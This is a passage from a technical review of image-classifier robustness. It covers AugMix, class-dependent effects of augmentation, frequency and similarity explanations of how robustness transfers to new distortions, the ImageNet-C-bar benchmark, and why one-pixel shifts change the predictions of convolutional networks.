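Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.80. The first chain rotates the picture and brings a dark patch of 0.30 to that position, the second shifts and stretches the picture and brings 0.60 there, and the third only posterises, which turns 0.80 into 0.75. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.15 + 0.18 + 0.15 = 0.48. If m is 0.4, the final pixel is 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.608. The original has 40% of the weight in this result, and the chains have 30%, 18% and 12%. The finished image looks like a photograph with faint, displaced copies of itself laid over it.

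AugMix also changes the loss. The program makes two mixed copies of each image, and the network returns a list of class probabilities for each of them and for the original. Call these lists p₀, p₁ and p₂, and their average M. The loss is

ℓ(p₀, y) + λ·JS(p₀, p₁, p₂), where JS = (KL[p₀‖M] + KL[p₁‖M] + KL[p₂‖M]) / 3.

KL[p‖M] is the sum of p log(p/M) over the classes, and measures how far one image's probabilities, p, are from the average, M. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero when the network gives the same probabilities for all three images. If it gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and "cat" the rest, JS is about 0.14. λ sets how heavily this disagreement counts.

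The part of the loss that uses the label is computed only on the original image. The mixed copies affect training through the consistency term, which rewards the network for making the same prediction on them as on the original. This term resembles the one that Hernández-García and colleagues added, but it applies to the network's output rather than to the features of every layer.

### What AugMix gained, and from which part

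Hendrycks and colleagues report that AugMix cut the error on CIFAR-10-C from 28.4% to 12.4%, though the averages in their table, which covers four network designs, are 29.0% and 12.5%. On CIFAR-100-C the average error fell from 55.6% to 38.3%. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, the mCE fell from 80.6 to 68.4, and the error on clean images fell from 23.9% to 22.4%. None of the 15 distortions appeared in training. Hendrycks and colleagues left out noise, blur, and the colour and contrast operations, as well as Cutout, which blanks out a square of the picture.

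To find out which parts of the method made it effective, they trained a Wide ResNet, a wider variant of ResNet, with some of those parts removed.

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C (%) | Error on CIFAR-100-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| One random chain of operations | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| One random chain + consistency term | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Mixed chains, no consistency term | 13.1 | 39.8 |
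| AugMix (mixed chains + consistency term) | 11.2 | 35.9 |

Random operations alone account for 9.9 of the 15.7 points by which AugMix lowers error on CIFAR-10-C. Mixing removes another 3.9 points without the consistency term and 3.5 with it. The consistency term lowers error by about two points on CIFAR-10-C and by up to four on CIFAR-100-C. Adding Mixup, which blends two different photographs and their labels, to AugMix raised the CIFAR-10-C error to 13.3%.

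On ImageNet-C, random chains accounted for a smaller share of AugMix's gain, lowering the mCE from 80.6 to 76.1, little more than a third of the total. This comparison is less clean because longer training may explain some of AugMix's lead. Its network trained for 180 epochs, a figure the paper gives for only one of the competing methods.

Rusak and colleagues tested the published AugMix network beside their own. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths.

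| Distortion | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 58 | 41 |
| Shot noise | 27 | 59 | 41 |
| Impulse noise | 24 | 57 | 38 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 47 | 48 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 27 | 38 | 35 |
| Motion blur | 39 | 43 | 54 |
| Zoom blur | 36 | 42 | 49 |
| Snow | 33 | 35 | 40 |
| Frost | 38 | 44 | 44 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 | 47 |
| Brightness | 68 | 68 | 69 |
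| Contrast | 39 | 39 | 51 |
| Elastic stretching | 45 | 50 | 52 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 55 | 57 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 62 | 60 |
| Average of all 15 | 39.2 | 49.4 | 48.3 |
| Average without the three noises | 42.3 | 47.1 | 50.4 |

Apart from noise itself, noise training helped most with distortions that disturb fine detail, such as frosted glass, pixelation and JPEG compression. It made no difference to results for contrast or brightness, and made those for fog two points worse. AugMix improved every row, though by only a point for fog and for changed brightness. Its gain of 15 points on motion blur may be partly because a photograph averaged with shifted copies of itself looks rather like one blurred by motion. Rusak and colleagues likewise point out that posterised images look like JPEG-compressed ones.

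Both methods carried over unevenly to distortions outside the training set, so neither network had merely memorised the distortions it was trained on. Both also left a large gap between accuracy on clean and distorted images. The published AugMix network classified 77.5% of clean images correctly but fewer than half of the distorted ones.

### Classes that lose while the average rises

An operation applied at the same strength to every class may not keep the label correct for all of them. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with random cropping, and varied the smallest share of the picture that a crop could keep from 100% (no cropping) down to the usual 8%. Average accuracy rose as the crops became more severe, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic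 gown" from 62% to 40%. Each of these figures is an average over 20 training runs.

Balestriero and colleagues attribute this to differences in how much of a picture is needed to recognise each class. When they tested six pretrained networks on cropped images, the networks could still recognise some classes from 8% of the picture, but others became harder to recognise once a crop kept less than about half. If a crop removes the evidence for the label and the network learns to give that label anyway, it has learned something false. This explanation is incomplete, though, because they found similar drops in accuracy for particular classes with weight decay, which penalises large weights and doesn't change the images.

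Training with random crops can also lower accuracy on tasks that involve no cropping. Balestriero and colleagues froze the ImageNet networks and trained only a new final layer on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 10,000 species. Using random crops to train the original network lowered accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%.

Estimates of how many classes lose accuracy vary. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) reports that random crops lowered accuracy in about 12% of ImageNet classes compared with a fixed central crop, with "cassette player" losing 22 points. Balestriero and colleagues used a stricter statistical test and could rule out an improvement for 4.5% of classes with ResNet-50, and for 1% or fewer with two newer designs. Accuracy on a single class is noisy because ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so one image changes it by two points.

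Some of the lost accuracy comes from ImageNet's labels, which allow only one answer per image even where several would be right. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation*, repeated the cropping experiment and also scored it with labels from human annotators who had accepted every plausible answer. For the 50 worst-hit classes, the average loss in accuracy shrank from 5% to 1%. Accuracy on "barn spider" had dropped from 63% to 47% under the original labels, but under the new labels it was highest with the most severe crops.

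The remaining losses come mostly from confusing related classes. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the confusions that strong cropping made worse and found that about 53% were between similar things, such as a frying pan and a wok. Another 21% were between things that often appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard, 16% were between labels with practically the same meaning ("sunglass" and "sunglasses"), and 10% were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow. They traced these confusions to overlap between classes. For example, a severe crop of a car may show only a wheel, so the network learns to call the wheel "car" and then gives pictures of wheels the same label.

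This explains why accuracy did not recover when Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping the classes that suffered. Leaving the wheels uncropped does not help while the network still learns from cropped cars that a wheel is a car. When Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy on the 50 harmed classes fell from 53.9% to 43.0%. They then used milder crops for the 50 classes that the network had begun to predict wrongly most often, such as "car". Accuracy on the harmed classes rose to 56.3%, and the overall average fell by only 0.1 points. Milder crops for every class would have raised accuracy on the harmed classes to 59.1% but lowered the average by two points.

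Kirichenko and colleagues found the same kind of confusion with colour augmentation and with RandAugment. Both often affected pairs of classes that differ in colour or texture. They did not test AugMix, but RandAugment uses a similar set of operations.

Augmentation can also lower average accuracy. *AugMix* raised clean accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points in its own tests, but *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) reports that it lowered accuracy there by 0.15 points from a baseline of 69.5%. It also reports losses of 0.6 points for RandAugment, 2.6 for PixMix, which mixes photographs with fractals and other patterns, and 15.1 for StyleAug, which repaints photographs in random styles. On CIFAR-10, however, AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix each raised clean accuracy by more than five points.

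### Results from 2025 and 2026

Until recently, the leading method for the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 on RobustBench, a public robustness ranking, was NoisyMix, which uses handcrafted rules to combine AugMix and its consistency term with noise and the blending of different images. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, did better by training on both real images and synthetic ones, drawn from a million made by a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They also repainted some of the images in the style of random paintings and applied TrivialAugment, which picks simple operations at random. Accuracy reached 93.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C. The best AugMix network of 2019 had reached 89.1% and 65.1%, though with a different design.

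Siedel and colleagues suspected that synthetic images have convincing shapes but slightly wrong textures, and that repainting replaces those textures with arbitrary ones. Consistent with this, repainting made the synthetic images more useful for training, even though it made them less like real photographs by a standard measure. On CIFAR-100, accuracy and robustness peaked when they repainted 40% to 50% of the synthetic images, which made the measured distance from real photographs about three to four times as large.

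Newer augmentation methods do not always make networks more robust. *S²-FracMix* (2026), which mixes parts of images, reaches 53.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100-C with a ResNet-18. That is higher than the other mixing methods in its comparison, but the weakest of the four AugMix networks had already scored 57.3%. On ImageNet, *InstructMixup* (2026) edits the most prominent patches of a picture according to written instructions. It reports an error rate 5.5 points lower than its baseline under Gaussian noise and 2.5 points lower on clean images.

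*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares several approaches on ImageNet-C and on a companion test with distortions chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C. Lower mean corruption error (mCE) is better.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE, ImageNet-C | mCE, companion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 75.7 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 76.2 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
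| ResNet-50, TrivialAugment | 76.7 | 70.3 | 75.5 |
| ResNet-50, Mixup | 76.7 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 80.7 | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe + Suppress and Diversify | 79.5 | 61.5 | 65.0 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern recipe | 84.0 | 53.6 | 53.1 |

AugMix's result in the table is surprisingly weak. Hendrycks and colleagues reported an mCE of 68.4, and Rusak and colleagues measured 65 on the published network, so AugMix's rank below TrivialAugment on ImageNet-C deserves little weight. The "modern recipe" combines stronger augmentation with better optimisation. Siedel and colleagues report that the augmentation in the version behind PyTorch's leading networks consists of TrivialAugment, Mixup, pasting in patches from other images, and random erasing. The recipe lowered the mCE by about 10 points on ImageNet-C and 13 on the companion test, so its benefit did not depend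 on the particular distortions in ImageNet-C.

Yang and colleagues propose a method that, between epochs, keeps the half of the network's filters whose output changes least when an image is distorted and replaces the rest with flipped, transposed or shuffled copies of that half. Used with the modern recipe, it lowered the ImageNet-C score by another five points but the companion score by only about one, and it reduced clean accuracy by 1.2 points. Replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-base, a newer convolutional design, lowered both scores by about 13 points, more than any single augmentation method in the table. An mCE of 53.6 still corresponds to errors on roughly 42% of distorted images, compared with 16% of clean ones.

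## What decides whether robustness carries over to a new distortion

Training on Gaussian noise improves a network's accuracy on pixelated and JPEG-compressed images but not on foggy ones, and AugMix helps far more with motion blur than with fog. Researchers have two main explanations for such patterns. In the frequency account, whether robustness carries over depends on whether the new distortion alters the coarse or the fine variation in an image. In the similarity account, it depends on how closely the distortion resembles something in the training set.

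### Coarse and fine variation in an image

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own spacing, direction and strength. Wide stripes, which have a low frequency, represent gradual changes across the image, such as the shift from a bright sky to a dark field, while narrow, high-frequency stripes represent edges, fur and grain. In photographs, low frequencies are much stronger than high ones.

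In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images. Networks given only low frequencies still classified over 30% of images correctly, although the images looked like blobs of colour. Those given only high frequencies reached 50%, using detail that people can barely see. Both ranges therefore help identify an object, and augmentation could shift a network's reliance from one to the other.

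Yin and colleagues described each distortion by subtracting the original image from the distorted one and measuring how strong each frequency was in the difference. Fog and contrast changes mostly alter low frequencies, and many blurs alter high ones. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, so it has a larger share of high frequencies than a photograph does.

They then measured a network's sensitivity to each frequency by adding one wave at a time to the test images:

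x′ = x + r·v·U,

where U is a single wave pattern of standard size, v sets its strength, and r is +1 or −1 at random. The error rates for all the waves together form a map of the frequencies at which the network is weak. On CIFAR-10, a network with ordinary training made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Training on Gaussian noise greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies and slightly increased them at the lowest. When the researchers added strong noise only at the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one.

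The table shows how this trade-off affected accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, in percent. The filtered network was trained and tested on images with their high frequencies removed. AutoAugment is a mixture of operations that a search algorithm selected for accuracy on ordinary images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations because CIFAR-10-C tests both.

| Distortion | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | High frequencies filtered out | AutoAugment |
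|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 74 | 78 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 90 | 92 | 71 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 57 | 80 | 88 | 76 |
| Defocus blur | 85 | 84 | 91 | 92 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 86 | 85 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 69 | 95 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 82 | 95 |
| Average of all 15 | 77 | 83 | 83 | 86 |

The filtered network provides the most direct evidence that frequency is a cause, because it never trained on noise. Its accuracy still rose on noise, pixelation and blur, and fell on fog and contrast. On ImageNet, the opposite filter, which removes the lowest frequencies, raised accuracy from 57% to 65% on fog and from 44% to 49% on contrast.

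How much accuracy a network loses on fog depends on the details of its training. When Yin and colleagues added noise to every training image, ImageNet accuracy fell by about ten points on fog and nine on contrast. Rusak and colleagues left half of each batch clean, and accuracy on fog fell by only two points.

### Cases that frequency does not explain

Frequency alone does not decide what carries over, because training on noise with the same frequencies as a distortion can make a network less robust to that distortion. Yin and colleagues found this with fog, which is mostly low-frequency. They trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. This lowered accuracy on the strongest fog from 74% to 46%, and on every milder fog too, even though the network became more robust to single low-frequency waves.

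They suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because low frequencies hold most of a photograph's content. The measurement records how strong each wave is but not how the waves line up, so fog and "fog noise" can have matching measurements but look different.

Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *AR2*, found another sign that low-frequency distortions are harder to train on. They repaired networks for one distortion at a time by training them to use the same regions in clean and distorted copies of an image. These repairs rarely reduced accuracy on other distortions, but six of the harmful cases came from repairs for contrast and one from fog.

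Frequency also does not explain some of the blur results. Motion and defocus blur mainly alter high frequencies, yet noise training lowered accuracy on motion blur by four points and did not improve it on defocus blur. AutoAugment's results are even harder to explain by frequency, since it improved accuracy on every distortion except pixelation, including both noise and fog. Yin and colleagues took this as a reason to train on more varied operations, and acknowledged that frequency does not always predict transfer.

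Later tests have also given mixed results. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. They measured the share of its accuracy each network kept on images with only the lowest or only the highest frequencies. The share kept on low frequencies had no meaningful correlation with most kinds of generalisation, but the share kept on high frequencies had a moderate to strong one. This counts against a general rule that networks should favour low frequencies. It is weaker evidence against the trade-off Yin and colleagues described, because gains on noise and losses on fog could partly cancel in an average over many distortions.

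The account works better when researchers know which frequencies a network relies on for a given task. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks such as classifying tissue scans and fabrics, where the answer depends on texture, the repeated local pattern of a surface. They removed one frequency component at a time from the test images and found that the networks depended mostly on a few of the lowest. Even the mildest fog reduced these networks' accuracy by as much as 70%, while mild Gaussian blur had little effect. Removing the lowest frequencies from both training and test images raised accuracy under fog by up to 40%. On CIFAR-10, where the network relied on a wider range of frequencies, fog did little harm.

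Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested whether changing the frequencies a network uses makes it more robust to adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes computed to mislead it. Networks trained to match human brain activity resist these attacks better, and the improvement correlated at 0.98 with reliance on a middle band of frequencies. But when they trained networks directly to use that band, robustness did not improve and sometimes fell. Steering networks towards low frequencies produced only modest gains, despite a much larger shift in the frequencies used. Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequencies is probably a by-product of whatever makes the brain-matched networks robust. They did not test noise, blur or fog, so the result may not hold for those.

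### Measuring how similar two transformations are

In a small initial experiment in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained CIFAR-10 networks on images overlaid with altered copies of themselves, using one simple operation per network to alter the copies. Networks trained with geometric operations did much better on motion blur than an ordinarily trained network, but those trained with colour operations did not. None of the networks had trained on blur, but overlaid shifted copies resemble motion blur, so the test was not independent of the training.

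To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues describe each transformation t by its typical effect on a network's features:

f(t) = average over images x of [g(t(x)) − g(x)].

Here g(x) denotes the features in the last layer before the output of a network trained without any of the augmentations under study. Two transformations are close if they move these features in nearly the same direction by nearly the same amount, even if they change the pixels differently.

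The distance between a set of augmentations A and a distortion c is then

d(A, c) = min over a in A of ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖,

where f̄(c) is the average of f over random versions of the distortion. Mintun and colleagues call this the minimal sample distance. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they sampled 100,000 augmentations from each scheme and kept only the distance to the closest one.

Mintun and colleagues measure the distance from a distortion to the closest augmentation, because using the average augmentation would penalise variety. Suppose motion blur lies at 0 on a line and impulse noise at 10. A scheme that applies blur to 99% of images and impulse noise to 1% has an average position of 0.1, which is 9.9 away from impulse noise even though the scheme includes it. The minimal sample distance is 0. When they trained networks on mixtures of these two distortions, the error on impulse noise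 stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. Training apparently needs to include a helpful augmentation only occasionally.

They next used each of the 512 possible subsets of AugMix's nine basic operations as an augmentation scheme. For each distortion in CIFAR-10-C, they compared the schemes' distances with the errors of networks trained with those schemes. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated, exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 distortions. It was 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur, but only 0.35 for pixelation, 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.27 for brightness. The distance between averages was generally a poor predictor of error.

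The number of operations could explain part of this correlation, because a scheme with more operations tends to produce something close to any given distortion and might also train a better network for other reasons. Two further results make it unlikely that this explains the whole effect. Adding solarisation, which inverts bright pixels, brought schemes closer to impulse noise but not to motion blur, while adding sideways shifts brought them closer to motion blur but not to impulse noise.

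The other result comes from networks trained on fixed selections of AugMix's augmentations. About 1,000 chosen at random worked as well as the full, unlimited variety. About 100 chosen for their closeness to the test distortions beat full AugMix by around one point at best. Choosing the most distant ones instead made performance around five points worse. The close and distant selections could be equal in size, so the number of augmentations cannot explain the difference between them.

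### A benchmark of distant distortions

If similarity to the test explains part of a method's success, the method should do worse on distortions unlike those in the test. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to check this. They created 30 new distortions, including sparkles, checkerboards and wave patterns, and generated many sets of ten on which an ordinary network's average error was within a point of its error on ImageNet-C. They then chose the ten distortions that contributed most to the sets' distance from ImageNet-C. They fixed this procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed.

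The table gives ResNet-50's error in percent and the gain over ordinary training in percentage points. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches. DeepAugment alters images by disturbing the internal features of an image-to-image network. Stylized-ImageNet repaints photographs in the styles of paintings. Adversarial noise is Rusak and colleagues' method of training against a second network.

| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C-bar | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, ImageNet-C-bar |
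|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method gained less on the distant distortions. AugMix and Patch Gaussian performed almost equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the distant distortions AugMix kept about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth. On CIFAR-10, AugMix had an error of 11.1% on the familiar distortions and 16.0% on a comparable set of distant ones, while ordinary training had an error of 27% on both.

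Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness came mainly from their design or from extra data, and found no consistent decline on the new distortions, so these distortions are not simply harder. A small vision transformer, for example, had an error of 44.5% on ImageNet-C and 41.1% on ImageNet-C-bar. These networks differ from the others in many ways, so they are only a rough control, but the results support the view that the augmentation methods had benefited from similarity to ImageNet-C.

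The averages also depend heavily on which distortions are in the set. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error by 31 points on a single added wave, but by only about two points on a sparkle pattern. Without the checkerboard and the scattered dark pixels, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had average errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as ordinary training at 57.4%.

The distance measure also has a weakness. It places the dark-pixel noise far from ImageNet-C, but that noise is similar in kind to ImageNet-C's impulse noise, and every method improved robustness to it. Geirhos and colleagues had found the reverse problem, where robustness did not transfer between two noises that look alike to people. Neither this distance nor human judgement is a fully reliable guide to whether robustness will transfer.

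### What a benchmark score measures

A score on ImageNet-C therefore partly measures the overlap between the training operations and the test distortions. Excluding the exact test distortions from training reduces this overlap but does not eliminate it. Mintun and colleagues compare this to an ordinary learning problem, with the augmentations as the training set and the distortions as the test set. Both sets are tiny. Several augmentation schemes each use around ten basic operations, and ImageNet-C has 15 distortions. Mintun and colleagues recommend tuning a method on one group of distortions and testing it on a dissimilar group.

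Some researchers check whether their training augmentations overlap with their test distortions. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) trains one classifier with a full set of augmentations and another without the zoom and brightness operations that resemble its test changes. It bases its conclusions about robustness on the second classifier, because the first one's robustness "could come from its overlap with the test perturbations". The second classifier still trains on blur and noise, which the paper acknowledges may contribute to its robustness.

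However, overlap does not account for all the gains. AugMix still lowered error on ImageNet-C-bar by 5.3 points, and DeepAugment combined with AugMix lowered it by 9.4. Mintun and colleagues argue that a scheme with many different operations is more likely to include one that resembles an unanticipated distortion. Adding dissimilar operations usually does little harm, provided that a similar one is also present. On this view, broad schemes also generalise through similarity, but to a wider range of distortions.

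Later measurements suggest that AugMix's gain on distant distortions is real. In *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024) found that it raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 4.2 points on ImageNet-C and 4.7 on ImageNet-C-bar. Yang and colleagues also measured similar improvements on these two benchmarks. Mintun and colleagues had earlier found a gain of about five points on distant distortions too, but their gain on ImageNet-C was twice what Vaish and colleagues found. TrivialAugment, some of whose operations overlap with ImageNet-C, fits the similarity account better. Vaish and colleagues found that it gained 4.2 points on ImageNet-C and 1.9 on ImageNet-C-bar.

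Vaish and colleagues' own method adds random waves to the training images. It raised accuracy from 39.2% to 46.2% on ImageNet-C and from 39.9% to 47.6% on ImageNet-C-bar. The largest improvements were on noise, including single waves and concentric sine waves, two of the distortions Mintun and colleagues added in ImageNet-C-bar. Although that benchmark is distant from ImageNet-C, these distortions resemble the waves used in training, so part of the gain may again come from overlap between training and test distortions.

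*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* argues instead that augmentation helps if some altered copies lie very close to the original image. Training on such copies keeps the loss low around each image. The paper's proofs connect this to flat minima, settings of the weights where small changes barely raise the loss. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix, which produce some very close copies, lowered error on both the familiar and the distant distortions. DeepAugment and StyleAug, which produce almost none, raised error on the distant ones. For ordinary training, the paper reports only 8% error on CIFAR-10's distant set, while Mintun and colleagues measured 27% with the same network design, so the sizes of these changes may not be comparable between the two studies.

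Comparing DeepAugment with AugMix tests this explanation, because the two methods produce about the same number of close copies on ImageNet. In the same experiment, DeepAugment lowered the ImageNet-C error from 69.4% to 56.7%, while AugMix hardly changed it. Closeness to the original image may help explain which methods fail, but it does not predict how much a method will gain.

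## Why a one-pixel shift can change the answer

When Azulay and Weiss moved test images by one pixel, up to about 30% of convolutional networks' answers changed. Such a small shift should have little effect, because the networks' filters do the same calculation at every position and random crops during training show the networks each object in many places.

The experiments tested six networks already trained on ImageNet, from two software packages, each on 1,000 randomly chosen images. The crop protocol cut a random square out of a photograph, as in training, then moved the square by one pixel diagonally to get a second image. The black-border protocol shrank the photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels, placed it at a random position on a black canvas of 224 by 224 pixels, and then moved it by one pixel. A third protocol replaced the black with colours blended from the photograph.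 The fourth left the photograph in place and enlarged it by one pixel. People can hardly see the difference between the images in any of these pairs.

The table shows how often the network's first choice changed, in percent. DenseNet-121 is another convolutional design.

| Network | Crop | Black border |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (PyTorch) | 6 | 18 |
| VGG-16 (Keras) | 5 | 11 |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6 | 20 |
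| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14 | 29 |
| DenseNet-121 (PyTorch) | 7 | 19 |

The often-quoted 30% therefore applies to the least stable networks on small, bordered photographs. With ordinary crops, most of the networks in the table changed their answer about 6% of the time. That is still a lot for a shift that, unlike an adversarial attack, was not chosen to change the answer. Near-ties between two classes don't fully explain the changes. In the PyTorch ResNet-50, the probability of the first choice moved by an average of 4 percentage points with crops and 9 with black borders.

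### Downsampling and the sampling theorem

Convolutions are equivariant to shifts, and many classifiers end with global average pooling, which averages each feature over all positions. A network built only from these parts would be invariant to shifts.

Most networks also downsample, which means that several of their layers keep only every second position to save computation. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks tested, the positions that remain at the end are 60 pixels apart in the original image. Azulay and Weiss therefore expect exact invariance only for shifts by a multiple of 60 pixels in both directions, which is one shift in 3,600.

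Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives a small example with max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood. Pooling the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in successive pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts by one place, with the last value wrapping round to the start, pooling gives 1, 1, 1, 1. The sum doubles from 2 to 4, so the average over positions doubles too.

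According to the sampling theorem, downsampling preserves a signal completely only if the new sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. At lower rates, fine waves show up as coarser ones that were not in the original signal, an error called aliasing. Aliasing is why wheels in films sometimes seem to turn backwards.

Azulay and Weiss use the theorem to work out when pooling still gives invariance. Let r(x) be the response of a feature at position x, and let xᵢ be the positions that remain after downsampling. The feature is shiftable if the remaining responses are enough to reconstruct all the others:

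r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ),

where B is a fixed curve for filling in the gaps. Adding up both sides over all positions x gives

Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ).

K is the total of the curve B, which is the same wherever the curve is centred. Shifting the image only moves the responses r(x), so the sum on the left stays the same. The sum over the positions kept after subsampling must therefore stay the same too, which makes global pooling invariant to the shift.

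A feature that responds only when an eye lies exactly in the centre of its window is not shiftable. If the layer downsamples by keeping only even positions, the response vanishes whenever the eye falls on an odd one. The response can survive if the feature also responds, more weakly, to an eye slightly off centre.

### Why blurring first is not enough

The standard fix for aliasing is to blur a signal before downsampling it, which removes the waves that are too fine for the samples to capture. This works in a linear system, but it can fail in neural networks because they also apply nonlinear steps, most commonly the ReLU, which sets every value below a threshold to zero. Azulay and Weiss illustrate the problem by comparing a single spike with the same spike moved by one place.

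| Step | Signal | Sum | Shifted signal | Sum after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single spike | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| After blurring | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 16 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 16 |
| Every second value | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 8 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 8 |
| ReLU, threshold 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 6 |

The sums match until the ReLU, which sets one signal to zero and leaves a 6 in the other. (A standard ReLU would also subtract the threshold and leave a 1, but the sums would still differ.) More blur does not solve this. Azulay and Weiss construct a similar failure with an ideal filter, which removes exactly the frequencies that are too high. Blurring alone therefore cannot guarantee that a network's features are shiftable, because that depends on the learned weights.

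Sensitivity to a one-pixel shift increases with depth in the network. When Azulay and Weiss trained new classifiers on the intermediate layers of existing networks, the shift changed fewer than 5% of the answers based on early layers and a larger share of the answers based on later layers.

### Photographer's bias

Downsampling makes errors possible, but a network could still learn smooth features that survive it. Azulay and Weiss argue that training on random crops encourages this only for images like those in the training set, so the network gains only partial invariance. ImageNet's photographs are much alike because photographers tend to frame a subject in similar ways. When the researchers marked the eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers, they found that almost all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face. A network can do well on these without learning to recognise a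 small terrier in the corner of a picture.

Three results support this explanation. The first is that a one-pixel change altered about 10% of answers when the photograph nearly filled the canvas, but about 30% for the more modern networks when the photograph was only 100 pixels wide.

The researchers also measured how typical each test image was by comparing its features with those of its ten most similar training images. The chance of a changed answer was close to zero for the most typical images and approached 30% for the least typical. All of these images were ordinary crops, so neither black borders nor shrinking can explain the difference. But atypical images are also harder to classify, and a network changes its answer more easily when its confidence is low. Azulay and Weiss found that a network's confidence also predicted how stable other networks were on an image, but apparently less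 well than typicality did.

Finally, the researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with no augmentation, with images shrunk and moved around on a black background, or with images enlarged and cropped. Augmentation made the networks' answers more stable mainly on images altered in the same way as in training. The researchers saw no sign that the networks had learned shift invariance in general.

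Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, found a similar limit. They trained a ResNet-18 on randomly shifted CIFAR-10 images, and it gave a test image and its shifted copy the same label 97.8% of the time. On upside-down images, the rate fell to 84.9%. But accuracy also fell, from 94% to 45%, so part of the instability may come from general uncertainty about upside-down objects.

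Other experiments found more transfer. In *Generalization to translation shifts*, Gunasekar (2022) argues that small photographs on a black canvas differ from the training images in more than position. To avoid this, Gunasekar added the same plain border to every training and test image, so that objects could move without loss of content. Training with random flips and shifts of up to four pixels made accuracy much more stable under shifts of up to eight pixels. This held for convolutional networks, a vision transformer and a network with no built-in knowledge of images. In some cases, training shifts of one or two pixels were enough.

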